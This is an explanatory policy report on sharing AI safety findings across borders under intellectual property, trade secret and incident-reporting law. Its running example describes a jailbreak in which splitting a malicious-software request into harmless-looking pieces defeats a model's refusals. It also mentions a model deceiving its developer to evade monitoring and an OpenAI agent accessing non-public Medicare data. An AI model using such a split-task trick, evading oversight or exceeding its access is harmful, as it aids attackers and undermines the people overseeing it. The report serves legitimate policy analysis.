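# Sharing AI safety findings between countries while protecting intellectual property

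## What counts as a safety finding, and which rights can keep it secret?

A safety finding is knowledge about how an artificial intelligence (AI) system can cause harm or how people can prevent that harm. Findings include warnings, incident reports, test results, test methods and mitigations. Mitigations are techniques that reduce a known risk, such as a training method or a safeguard. Governments have reason to exchange findings because a model from one country can cause harm in another, and a treaty could make this voluntary exchange mandatory.

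A treaty binds states, however, and the state that signs usually does not hold the findings. Most are held by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, which learn about a model's faults by building and running it. They have commercial reasons to keep that knowledge secret and legal rights that allow them to. Several governments also run AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, study their risks and produce some findings of their own. But Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, points out that the British and American institutes rely on good relations with companies for access to models. If an institute shares a company's information too freely, the company can stop supplying it unless the law requires otherwise. A government that promises to share safety findings with other governments must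 therefore first get them from a private owner, and may then have to protect them.

### Five layers of a finding

How much a company loses by sharing a finding depends on which part it shares. Suppose a developer discovers that its model refuses to write malicious software when a user asks outright, but will write it if the user splits the job into harmless-looking pieces. The developer's knowledge has five layers: the warning that the risk exists, the evidence for it, the test method that revealed it, the mitigation, and the underlying assets. The assets are the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves), its training data and its training recipe.

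The warning fits in one sentence: splitting a task can defeat refusals in models of this type. It tells a competitor where to look, which saves some searching. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) says that developers would learn faster from failure and repeat fewer mistakes if they told each other about incidents and near-misses. A rival would get those benefits, but nothing that makes its product better in other respects.

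The evidence, which consists of transcripts, success rates and a list of the models affected, is more valuable because a competitor can use it to judge how capable a model is and where it is weak. Thurnherr sorts information by how safely the two institutes could share it with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a forum in which institutes from several countries compare their work. Test results on an unreleased model should be withheld by default. Once the model is on the market, the same results move into a "gray area" that calls for case-by-case decisions. Sharing transcripts in bulk carries a further risk, because a rival can train its own model on them to copy the original model's abilities, a practice called distillation. Mondaq's *Can You Keep an AI Secret*, an article for lawyers, lists distillation among the ways outsiders extract trade secrets from AI systems.

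Sharing a test method saves competitors the work of building their own. Whether to share one depends on how detailed it is. Thurnherr proposes that institutes share general testing standards by default, along with software such as the British institute's Inspect platform. She puts complete methods, which include the tasks and the tricks for drawing out dangerous behaviour, in the gray area, more because they could be misused than because they could help competitors.

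The mitigation is the layer that other countries most need, but it is also the one that most resembles ordinary product engineering. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe safety techniques with "capability externalities", meaning that they improve a model's performance along with its safety. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A developer that shares such a technique gives away part of what makes its product sell. Some mitigations don't have this problem. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing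 anything sensitive about the weapons. A monitor that reads a user's requests together instead of one at a time might be a comparable case in AI, since a developer could describe the idea in a paragraph without sharing the model.

A competitor with the underlying assets could run the model, or build on it, without paying to train one. Most findings can be shared without these assets, so the developer in the example can warn everyone about split tasks without disclosing any weights. The hard cases are on the border with the layer above, where a mitigation is a training method that the developer can't explain without revealing some of the recipe.

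### Patents, copyright and trade secrets

No single intellectual property right covers an AI system. As Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* sets out, lawyers protect its components separately, using copyright for code, patents for systems and methods that qualify, and trade secrecy for weights, datasets and prompts. For a treaty, what matters is how disclosure affects each right.

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to make, use or sell an invention for at least twenty years from the filing date. In return, the applicant must describe the invention clearly and completely enough for a skilled person to carry it out, and patent offices make the description public. A patented mitigation is therefore not secret. Engineers anywhere can read how it works, but they need permission to use it where the patent is in force. An inventor who discloses an invention to the public before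 filing can lose the chance of a patent because the invention is no longer new, so a duty to publish a mitigation within days could prevent a developer that had not yet applied from patenting it. Whether a training method would qualify for a patent is uncertain. According to the World Intellectual Property Organization's guide *Developing and protecting AI systems*, the European Patent Office treats algorithms as abstract and unpatentable but accepts some inventions that apply them to a technical problem, while American courts have upheld a limited number of software patents without a clear rule for which ones qualify.

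Copyright survives publication too, but it protects much less of a finding. Under the treaty text on the Japan Patent Office's website, it covers expressions and not "ideas, procedures, methods of operation or mathematical concepts as such". The copyright holder of an incident report can stop others from copying its wording, but not from using the information in it. A competitor may also write new code that does the same job as a published test.

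Copyright also fits model weights poorly. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* explains that weights are numbers rather than program text, that no programmer controls their values, and that their form follows from their function. The article suggests that the European Union's special database right might cover them instead, but only for EU-based companies and individuals, and only if courts accept that training counts as collecting existing material rather than creating new material.

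The remaining form of protection is trade secrecy, which covers information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Pooley (2013), then a deputy head of WIPO, wrote in *Trade Secrets* that businesses use secrecy more than any other form of protection. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it has become the default for algorithms and source code, partly because patents and copyright don't protect them well enough. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) writes that trade secrecy can also cover weight values and the datasets that a developer selects for training and testing. The holder doesn't have to register the secret or pay any office a fee, and keeps the protection for as long as the information stays secret.

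According to research for the UK government, "Once public, the trade secret is no longer a trade secret." A court can order the person who leaked it to pay damages, but it cannot make the information secret again. This is why trade secrets cause most of the conflict over safety findings. An owner loses nothing when a government publishes a mitigation that is already patented, but publishing one that the owner kept secret ends the right, in practice in every country at once, because competitors everywhere can read it.

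WIPO's guide to trade secrets explains that information stays legally secret when its holder shares it with a limited number of partners under an agreement that forbids them to disclose it. So a company can share information with a government, and that government can share it with another, without destroying the trade secret right, provided that every recipient accepts binding limits and keeps to them.

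### What TRIPS protects

The international rule on trade secrets is in TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which sets minimum protection in all member states. Article 39 deals with "undisclosed information". In the text that the WTO publishes, paragraph 2 applies to information that meets three conditions:

- It is secret, in the sense that people in the circles that normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it. A combination of known parts can qualify if the combination itself is unknown.
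- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps, under the circumstances, to keep it secret.

Well-guarded weights and training recipes should easily qualify as trade secrets, and an unpublished mitigation or test suite often will. A bare warning about a developer's own product may qualify too. WIPO's guide treats "negative" information as a possible trade secret, because a competitor who learns of a failure saves the time and money of repeating it. The guide's example is failed efforts to control a medicine's side effects, and a developer's discovery that a safeguard does not work is the same kind of information. The developer's claim looks weaker under the article's wording if secrecy only avoids bad publicity, since the secrecy has to provide a competitive advantage.

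Nobody checks trade secret claims in advance. The holder has to prove the three conditions only if it goes to court, and according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, most entities just assert trade secrecy even where the information may not qualify. The article cites a case over breathalyser software that its maker treated as proprietary. When outsiders saw the code, they found mainly general algorithms. A safety institute that receives a page marked "confidential" is in much the same position as the defendants before the code came out, because the label doesn't show whether the information qualifies.

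Companies reply that generous protection preserves the incentive to invest. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) compares this with computer security, where industry raised the same objection, but transparency grew anyway and the industry does not appear to have suffered crippling harm. The comparison is fair for warnings about flaws but less persuasive for training recipes, which rivals can use directly.

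The right in paragraph 2 is also limited. Holders must be able to stop others from disclosing, acquiring or using their information "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". A footnote defines this as covering at least breach of contract, breach of confidence and inducement to breach, as well as acquisition by third parties who knew of such practices or were grossly negligent in not knowing. The right does not cover independent discovery, so an institute that finds the split-task flaw by testing a public model has generally not taken anyone's secret, although a contract may forbid some kinds of probing. IPPT's *Trade Secrets* summarises the EU's trade secrets directive as making it lawful to acquire, use or disclose a secret to the extent that the law requires or allows it. The wording of Article 39.2 does not forbid a state from demanding a safety finding from a company, but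 problems can arise from what the state then does with it.

Paragraph 3 comes closer to that situation, because it concerns data that companies give to governments. Where a state requires undisclosed test data before it approves a medicine or an agricultural chemical with a new chemical ingredient, and the data took considerable effort to produce, it must protect them against unfair commercial use. It must also protect them against disclosure, "except where necessary to protect the public", or unless it takes steps to ensure that nobody uses them unfairly. (WTO members agreed in 2022 that the paragraph does not prevent the rapid approval of COVID-19 vaccines made under that year's decision.)

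Article 39.3 does not apply to AI, so it does not require a government that collects a developer's test results to protect them. It is still the nearest model in TRIPS for a treaty clause. Unlike ordinary trade secrecy, it means the state may let the public see the data and still stop a competitor from exploiting them. But TRIPS does not define when disclosure is "necessary", and an AI treaty that used the same wording would have the same gap.

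### Why compulsory licences do not reach know-how

A government can override a patent owner by issuing a compulsory licence, which lets someone use a patented invention without the owner's consent, usually for payment. Article 31 of TRIPS sets the terms. The authority must consider each case on its merits. The would-be user must first have tried to get a licence on reasonable commercial terms, unless there is a national emergency or similar urgency, or the use is public and non-commercial. The owner must receive adequate remuneration and be able to have the decision reviewed. The licence must also mainly serve the domestic market, with a special exception for exporting medicines, so if several countries needed the same patented AI mitigation, each would generally have to issue its own licence.

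All of this gives others permission to use an invention, which is enough for a patent because the description is already public. With a trade secret, anyone who works out the method independently may use it without a licence, but everyone else still needs to learn the method. Article 31 doesn't help them, because it concerns "the subject matter of a patent" and none of its conditions requires an owner to explain anything.

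*On compulsory licensing of trade secrets to safeguard public health* (2025), an article in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, explains that patents alone often don't give a second manufacturer enough information to reproduce drugs derived from living organisms. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Moderna pledged not to enforce its vaccine patents but declined to license its trade secrets to a World Health Organization hub in South Africa that was trying to make a similar vaccine, which delayed the hub's work. Countries trying to reproduce an AI safety mitigation would face the same problem if it depended on an unpublished training recipe.

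The article proposes that British law should allow compulsory licences of trade secrets, with compensation for the owner and strict confidentiality terms for the recipient. It argues that Article 39 permits this because a licensee acting on a government's authority has not obtained the secret dishonestly. That reading fits the text well, but the law is untried. A licensee who went on using the secret after the licence ended could still be competing unfairly.

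### Silence on other grounds

Intellectual property is only one reason safety findings are kept secret. A government can classify a finding for national security, export controls can block sending it abroad, and the finding may itself be dangerous to share. A company that waives its trade secret may therefore still be unable to share the finding.

Classification can apply to safety work that draws on knowledge states already guard. Bucknall and colleagues give the examples of tests for whether a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies of what AI-driven cyberattacks could do to a country's digital infrastructure, which may need a detailed account of that infrastructure. Export controls apply to listed items and technologies whether or not anyone has classified them. Researchers who want to work with colleagues in a rival country may first have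 to consult the United States' Commerce Control List, which includes encryption software.

Information can be hazardous whatever its legal status. In the split-task example, telling the public that the trick works comes close to telling attackers how to do it. So the layer that the company loses least by sharing may be among the riskiest to publish, at least until developers have a fix in place. Thurnherr similarly points out that criminals can use detailed test methods to draw out the same dangerous abilities that testers do.

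The distinction has practical consequences, because a remedy for one kind of secrecy may do nothing for another.

| Ground for silence | Who can lift it | What could make sharing acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial secrecy | The company, or a law that overrides it | Limits on use and disclosure, or payment |
| National security classification | The government that classified the material | Declassification, or an agreement between governments on handling secrets |
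| Export control | The exporting country's authorities | A licence or an exemption |
| Hazardous information | Nobody, while the danger lasts | Fewer recipients, less detail, or delay until a fix is in place |

Paying a developer for its finding doesn't make the finding less useful to an attacker, and a security clearance does little to protect a company if the official who holds it passes the finding to a rival. Several grounds for secrecy can also apply to the same document. Thurnherr gives the example of a report of a cyberattack on a major AI company. The full report could expose the company's weak points and make its model easier to steal, and she would keep it out of the international network for now. She adds that a less detailed version might be shareable.

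## Who must share AI safety findings today?

A developer that discovers the split-task flaw has to tell almost nobody. Laws in the European Union, California and New York require developers to report AI incidents to public authorities, but they mostly cover harm that has already happened, and the flaw has hurt no one yet. If an authority learns of the flaw, few rules require it to tell another country, and outside the EU those rules are weak.

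### What Europe requires of developers

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report incidents. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, meaning AI used in sensitive settings such as hiring or critical infrastructure. After a serious incident, the provider must tell the authorities of the member state where it happened. It must report as soon as it finds a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than fifteen days after learning of the incident. The limit falls to ten days if someone has died and to two if the incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

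This duty covers few systems for now. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

Article 55 matters more for frontier developers because it covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Since August 2025, developers of new models of this kind have had to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

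The phrase "without undue delay" leaves room for argument. The general-purpose AI code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, replaces it with fixed limits for companies that sign:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

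Signing is voluntary, and a signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign still has the duty in Article 55 but must show another way that it complies.

The split-task flaw would not count as a serious incident until someone used it to do damage. It might still reach the AI Office, because signatories also submit a Model Report explaining how they assessed and reduced a model's risks. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe its case for the model's safety no longer holds. A trick that defeats the model's main safeguard could meet that test, but the developer decides whether it does.

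Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of trade secrets and other business information, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and they must keep it secure and delete it when it is no longer needed. The article also preserves the authorities' power to exchange information and issue warnings. An authority could therefore alert the public to the split-task flaw while keeping the developer's transcripts confidential, although the article doesn't specify how detailed such a warning may be.

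### California, New York and the federal gap

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the largest companies.

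California's definition of an incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or injury. A theft that hurt nobody would trigger the five-day limit in the European code but no incident report in California. The definition also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is harmed, provided that this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

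SB 53 also gives the state some information before anything goes wrong. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the Office summaries of how they have assessed catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule agreed with the Office. These summaries can cover unreleased models, which makes them commercially sensitive, and the law exempts them and the incident reports from public records requests. After strongly considering the risk to trade secrets and security, the Office may forward reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but the law does not list foreign governments as recipients.

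New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but sets a shorter deadline for reporting a safety incident, at 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers are due to start registering in November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

No federal law requires frontier developers to report their safety findings to the government. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Publicly traded companies must disclose material cybersecurity incidents to investors, but a weakness in how a model refuses requests would rarely qualify. The state laws may not last either, because in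 December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

At the federal level, companies have only made promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his administration's name for AI. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. External auditors would probably record findings that companies now don't, but the reported terms don't require anyone to send them to the government.

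This matters for a treaty because most of the leading developers are in the United States. If the US government promised to share critical findings with other countries, it would depend on what companies volunteered or what California chose to forward. It would need a domestic reporting law to be sure of keeping the promise.

### What governments owe one another

Within the EU, a national authority that learns of a serious incident under Article 73 must notify the Commission immediately. Under Article 78, the Commission and member states may, but need not, exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where this is necessary and a confidentiality arrangement guarantees adequate protection. A treaty could supply that arrangement under existing EU law.

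The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence comes closest to creating a worldwide duty to share. It opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. Under Article 25, parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This expressly includes risks that have arisen in research and in the private sector. But "as appropriate" lets each government decide when to share, and the article sets no deadline or rule for handling secrets. States also don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests.

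The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. A year after it opened for signature, many states had signed it but too few had ratified it. Signing doesn't bind a state to Article 25. The United States signed under Biden, and Trump's hostility to international AI rules makes ratification unlikely while he is president.

Technical cooperation has gone further than the law. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024 and was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science by its members in December 2025. The new emphasis on measurement matches what members have exchanged. In a pilot exercise, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone could download. A later exercise led by Singapore compared how Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 behaved in ten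 languages, and a third, in July 2025, tested AI agents for data leaks, fraud and cyberattack skills.

In these exercises, institutes mostly shared test methods and results on models that were already available. They learned where their methods disagreed, for instance when translating a prompt changed the result. Developers did not have to reveal many secrets, so the exercises provide little evidence about whether the network could handle findings on an unreleased model.

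Smaller groups of countries have shared more findings. In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Both developers had agreed to give access, and the institutes published reports on the results. This example suggests that close allies can share findings when the developer consents, but it is less useful as a guide when a developer refuses or the recipient is a rival.

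### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have been trying to build such an exchange between rivals. In May 2026, their leaders agreed that the two governments should talk about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, the United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out export controls on chips, the most contested issue between the two countries.

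Within a week, the two governments announced they would set up the channel, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that a separate "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

They did not publish a definition of an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the fund manager Stephen Wu asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who will staff each end of the channel. If the term covers only attacks that one side might mistake for an act of war, the channel will work as a military hotline, and the split-task flaw would not be reported through it. A wider definition would bring in more safety findings but also more commercial secrets.

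The channel was still not operating in mid-November. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cited Reuters' sources as saying that communication had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two countries would then exchange test methods as well as warnings. His reported remarks did not cover mitigations or how the receiving government would protect a company's information.

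Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and little of what followed was about safety findings. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him calling this very important, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. In its account, China promised greater cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The White House had not yet released its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared after the summit.

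Trump went further on 20 November by announcing that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". He gave no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had said in Shenzhen, when asked what minimal safeguards would mean, that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. So the meeting added political support for an exchange, and perhaps a wider agenda, but no published duty to share anything.

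Other commitments discourage sharing. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains. VOA reports that they will work together to stop the theft or smuggling of sensitive AI technology, including the "knowledge" used to produce it. That probably doesn't cover a warning about a flaw, but it might cover a mitigation that reveals part of how a model was trained. An American official who wanted to send such a mitigation to Beijing would have to reconcile the two sets of commitments.

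### Global rules and the G20

The United States accepts talks with China but rejects global regulation. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that his country would "oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The same article reports that Xi had called over the summer for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. When he met Trump, Xi said that the two countries should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI", according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

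China's position is easier to build a treaty on, since early warning across borders requires someone to send the warnings. But Xi's statements don't commit Chinese developers to hand over findings. Under Chinese rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report the more serious cybersecurity incidents to Chinese authorities within an hour, and most other network operators must do so within four hours. The rules don't commit China to sharing those reports with anyone abroad.

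Trump's objection may also be limited to rules on what companies may build, which an alert channel doesn't impose. He backed the channel in September and the joint guardrails in November while opposing global rules throughout. A treaty that covers only the exchange of findings might fit that position better than one that sets safety standards. But in the Straits Times article on the talks, Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow, told AFP that any kind of arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

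Britain is trying to bring both powers into a wider agreement. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 leaders to agree in November 2027, after Britain takes over the group's presidency. One of its four safeguards would require developers to be transparent about risks and to report incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The British AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. For now, Britain has no AI law of its own that requires incident reporting.

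Expectations for Miami were low in early December. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, reports that Burnham will probably avoid any substantive move there and begin private talks instead. He needs the approval of both Washington and Beijing. On 4 December, King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles at a reception attended by executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies. One principle gives developers and deployers "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". But The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the drafters did not design the principles to shape future regulation.

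### What competitors tell one another

The quickest way to share the split-task warning might be to send it directly to other developers, without going through governments, because the developers are the ones who can check their own models for the flaw. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about risks to public safety and national security.

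The Forum's agreement covers vulnerabilities that could defeat a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The split-task flaw fits the first category well, so the agreement is the only arrangement here that clearly covers the finding before anyone has been hurt.

Companies outside the Forum, however, have no claim to the warnings, and none of those six members is Chinese. The Forum's public description includes no deadline for reporting and no penalty for failing to report, so each member can decide what to share. Members also have a reason to keep the exchange narrow, because rivals that discuss product plans risk an investigation under competition law. Governments learn what members have exchanged only if someone tells them.

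### What reaches the public

Most of what developers must publish describes their procedures. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes the role of outside evaluators. Readers learn whether the company tested for dangerous abilities and roughly what it concluded, but they seldom learn enough to repeat the test.

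The law lets developers redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This requires more of developers than marking a document confidential, because the attorney general can later compare the explanation with the original. The law doesn't give other countries any right to see the original. The European code similarly lets signatories protect sensitive commercial information in the summaries they publish.

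Incident reports reach the public with much less detail. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents reported to it. This could reveal a trend, but it would hardly help an engineer in another country fix a particular model.

In the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to be open about how they manage severe risks, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also said they should give trusted actors, including their home governments, the details they could not publish. The commitments let each company decide which actors to trust and did not cover what home governments should tell other countries.

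### The instruments compared

| Instrument and status | Who shares what | With whom | How fast | How secrets are protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73: binding, but little to apply to before December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems: serious incidents | National authorities, which notify the Commission | 2, 10 or 15 days at most | Article 78: confidentiality, minimal requests, deletion |
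| EU AI Act, Article 55: binding | Developers of models with systemic risk: serious incidents and possible corrective measures | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Article 78 |
| EU code of practice: voluntary to sign | Signatories: serious incidents and Model Reports | The AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days for incidents | Article 78; companies can edit public summaries |
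| California's SB 53: binding | Developers above 10^26 operations: critical safety incidents. The largest also share risk summaries | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk; summaries every three months | Exemption from public records requests; redaction of published documents |
| New York's RAISE Act: binding from January 2027 | Large developers: safety incidents | State authorities | 72 hours | Redaction of published documents |
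| White House Accord: voluntary | Six companies: internal controls and external audits | No duty to report to government among the reported terms | No reported deadline | No reported rule |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 25: binds only parties, once in force | Governments: "relevant and useful information" on AI's significant effects | Other parties | No deadline | No rule in the article |
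| International network of institutes: voluntary | Institutes: test methods and results, so far mostly on available models | Other members, and the public through reports | No deadline | Members choose what to share |
| US-China incident channel: agreed, not operating by mid-November 2026 | Both governments: AI incidents, with no published definition | Each other | No published deadline | No published rule |
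| Frontier Model Forum agreement: voluntary to join | Member companies: vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | Other members | No published deadline | Limited to members and to safety and security matters |

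## Why are AI safety findings withheld?

Few laws apply to a safety finding before someone has been hurt, so the developer usually decides whether to share it. Sharing will often leave the developer worse off, even when the benefit to others would outweigh its loss.

### What sharing costs the finder

An example with invented numbers shows the incentive. Suppose that five developers compete and one of them finds a mitigation for the split-task flaw. If it shares the mitigation:

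- It loses 15, because its rivals no longer have to solve the problem themselves and so catch up a little.
- It saves 4, because its rivals have fewer accidents, and their accidents would have harmed it too (by turning customers against AI, for instance).
- Each of the other four saves 10.

All five together gain 40 + 4 − 15 = 29, but the finder ends up with 4 − 15 = −11. If it considers only its own interests, it withholds the finding.

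A payment could persuade the finder to share. The finder would accept anything above 11, and its four rivals would together pay up to 40, so any price in between leaves all five better off. Agreeing on a price is harder, because each rival hopes the other three will pay and the mitigation will reach it anyway. Buyers also can't tell what a secret is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to buy it.

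The alternative is to require the finder to share. A duty that applied only to this finder would leave it 11 worse off. If the duty binds all five developers and each finds one mitigation, each loses 11 by sharing its own and saves 40 from the four it receives, a net gain of 29. A developer that broke the rule and kept its own mitigation would gain 40, so a purely voluntary promise is fragile.

Even a duty to share findings that applies to every developer can leave the leader worse off. With these numbers, a developer loses 11 for each finding it shares and saves 10 for each one it receives, so it loses overall if it makes more than about 48% of all findings. A company or country that is far ahead therefore has the most reason to resist it.

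The result also depends on what the developer shares. If the finder lost only 3 by sharing a warning alone and still avoided a loss of 4, it would share the warning without being asked. Developers would therefore probably share warnings fairly readily and guard mitigations. The example also leaves out the public, who can suffer from an accident without owning or using any of the five models, so the total loss from silence is probably larger than 29.

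### Safety methods that improve the product

A developer gives up the most of its lead when it shares a technique that makes a model both safer and more useful, as training on human feedback does. Test methods can have this problem too. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers use "elicitation" techniques that draw out its full ability. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This also improves performance on many tasks, and developers now include it in the standing instructions of some reasoning models. A developer that shared a new technique of this kind would help its rivals improve their products.

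Bucknall and colleagues distinguish the worry that safety research makes every country's models more capable, including in dangerous ways, from the worry that it helps a rival catch up. The first may be a reason for a country not to do the research at all, even alone, while the second only gives the leading country a reason to keep the results to itself. An outsider who hears that a method is "too sensitive to share" can't easily tell which worry is behind it.

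### Liability and antitrust

A written finding records what a company knew and when, and people harmed later can use that record in court. Reporting an incident can also create legal trouble that the company would have avoided by staying silent. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) gained access to non-public data in a web portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not reported it. OpenAI has since faced calls for legal repercussions, and the government is considering whether the breach violated Australian law.

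Kwon did not name fear of liability as a reason the company was slow to report. Companies gain little by admitting to that motive, so it is hard to say how much it matters.

Antitrust law creates a different risk when developers deal with one another. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and limits on output, as illegal "per se", whatever their effect. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

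The law firm Holland & Knight has written about proposals for AI developers to slow down together. It warns that a bare promise to hold models back could count as a limit on output under antitrust law, and that a safety motive would be unlikely to make it lawful. The firm thinks a court would treat companies very differently if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable. Sharing a mitigation resembles joint research, but it becomes legally risky if the developers also agree that nobody will release a model until it has the mitigation, or if the evidence they exchange reveals when a rival's next product is due.

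The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects joint research ventures from antitrust liability. It requires courts to judge them by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of three times that amount. But the act doesn't prevent lawsuits, and it doesn't cover exchanges of information about prices, costs or marketing that aren't necessary for the research.

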